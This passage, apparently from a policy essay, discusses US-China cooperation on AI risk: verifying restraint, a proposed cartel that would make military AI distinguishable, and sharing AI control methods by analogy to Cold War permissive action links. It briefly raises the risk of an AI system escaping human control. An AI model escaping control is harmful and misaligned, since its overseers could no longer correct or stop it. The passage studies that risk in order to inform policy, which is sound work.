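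The shared danger gives governments a reason for restraint only if they believe in it and can tell whether the other side is holding back. The US-China dialogue on AI lets them compare their views of the risks, but checking each other's restraint is harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make a ban hard to enforce in the 2040s even if it worked in the 2030s. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection, propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that would make military AI recognizable, such as distinct hardware. That could ease a security dilemma, but it would not stop a civilian system from escaping control.

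Sharing safety methods requires much less trust. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Rendall and colleagues want both countries to share ways of keeping AI under control for the same reason. Some of these methods might also make a rival's AI more useful to its military by making it follow orders more reliably. Each government would have to weigh that danger against the danger of the rival losing control of its AI.
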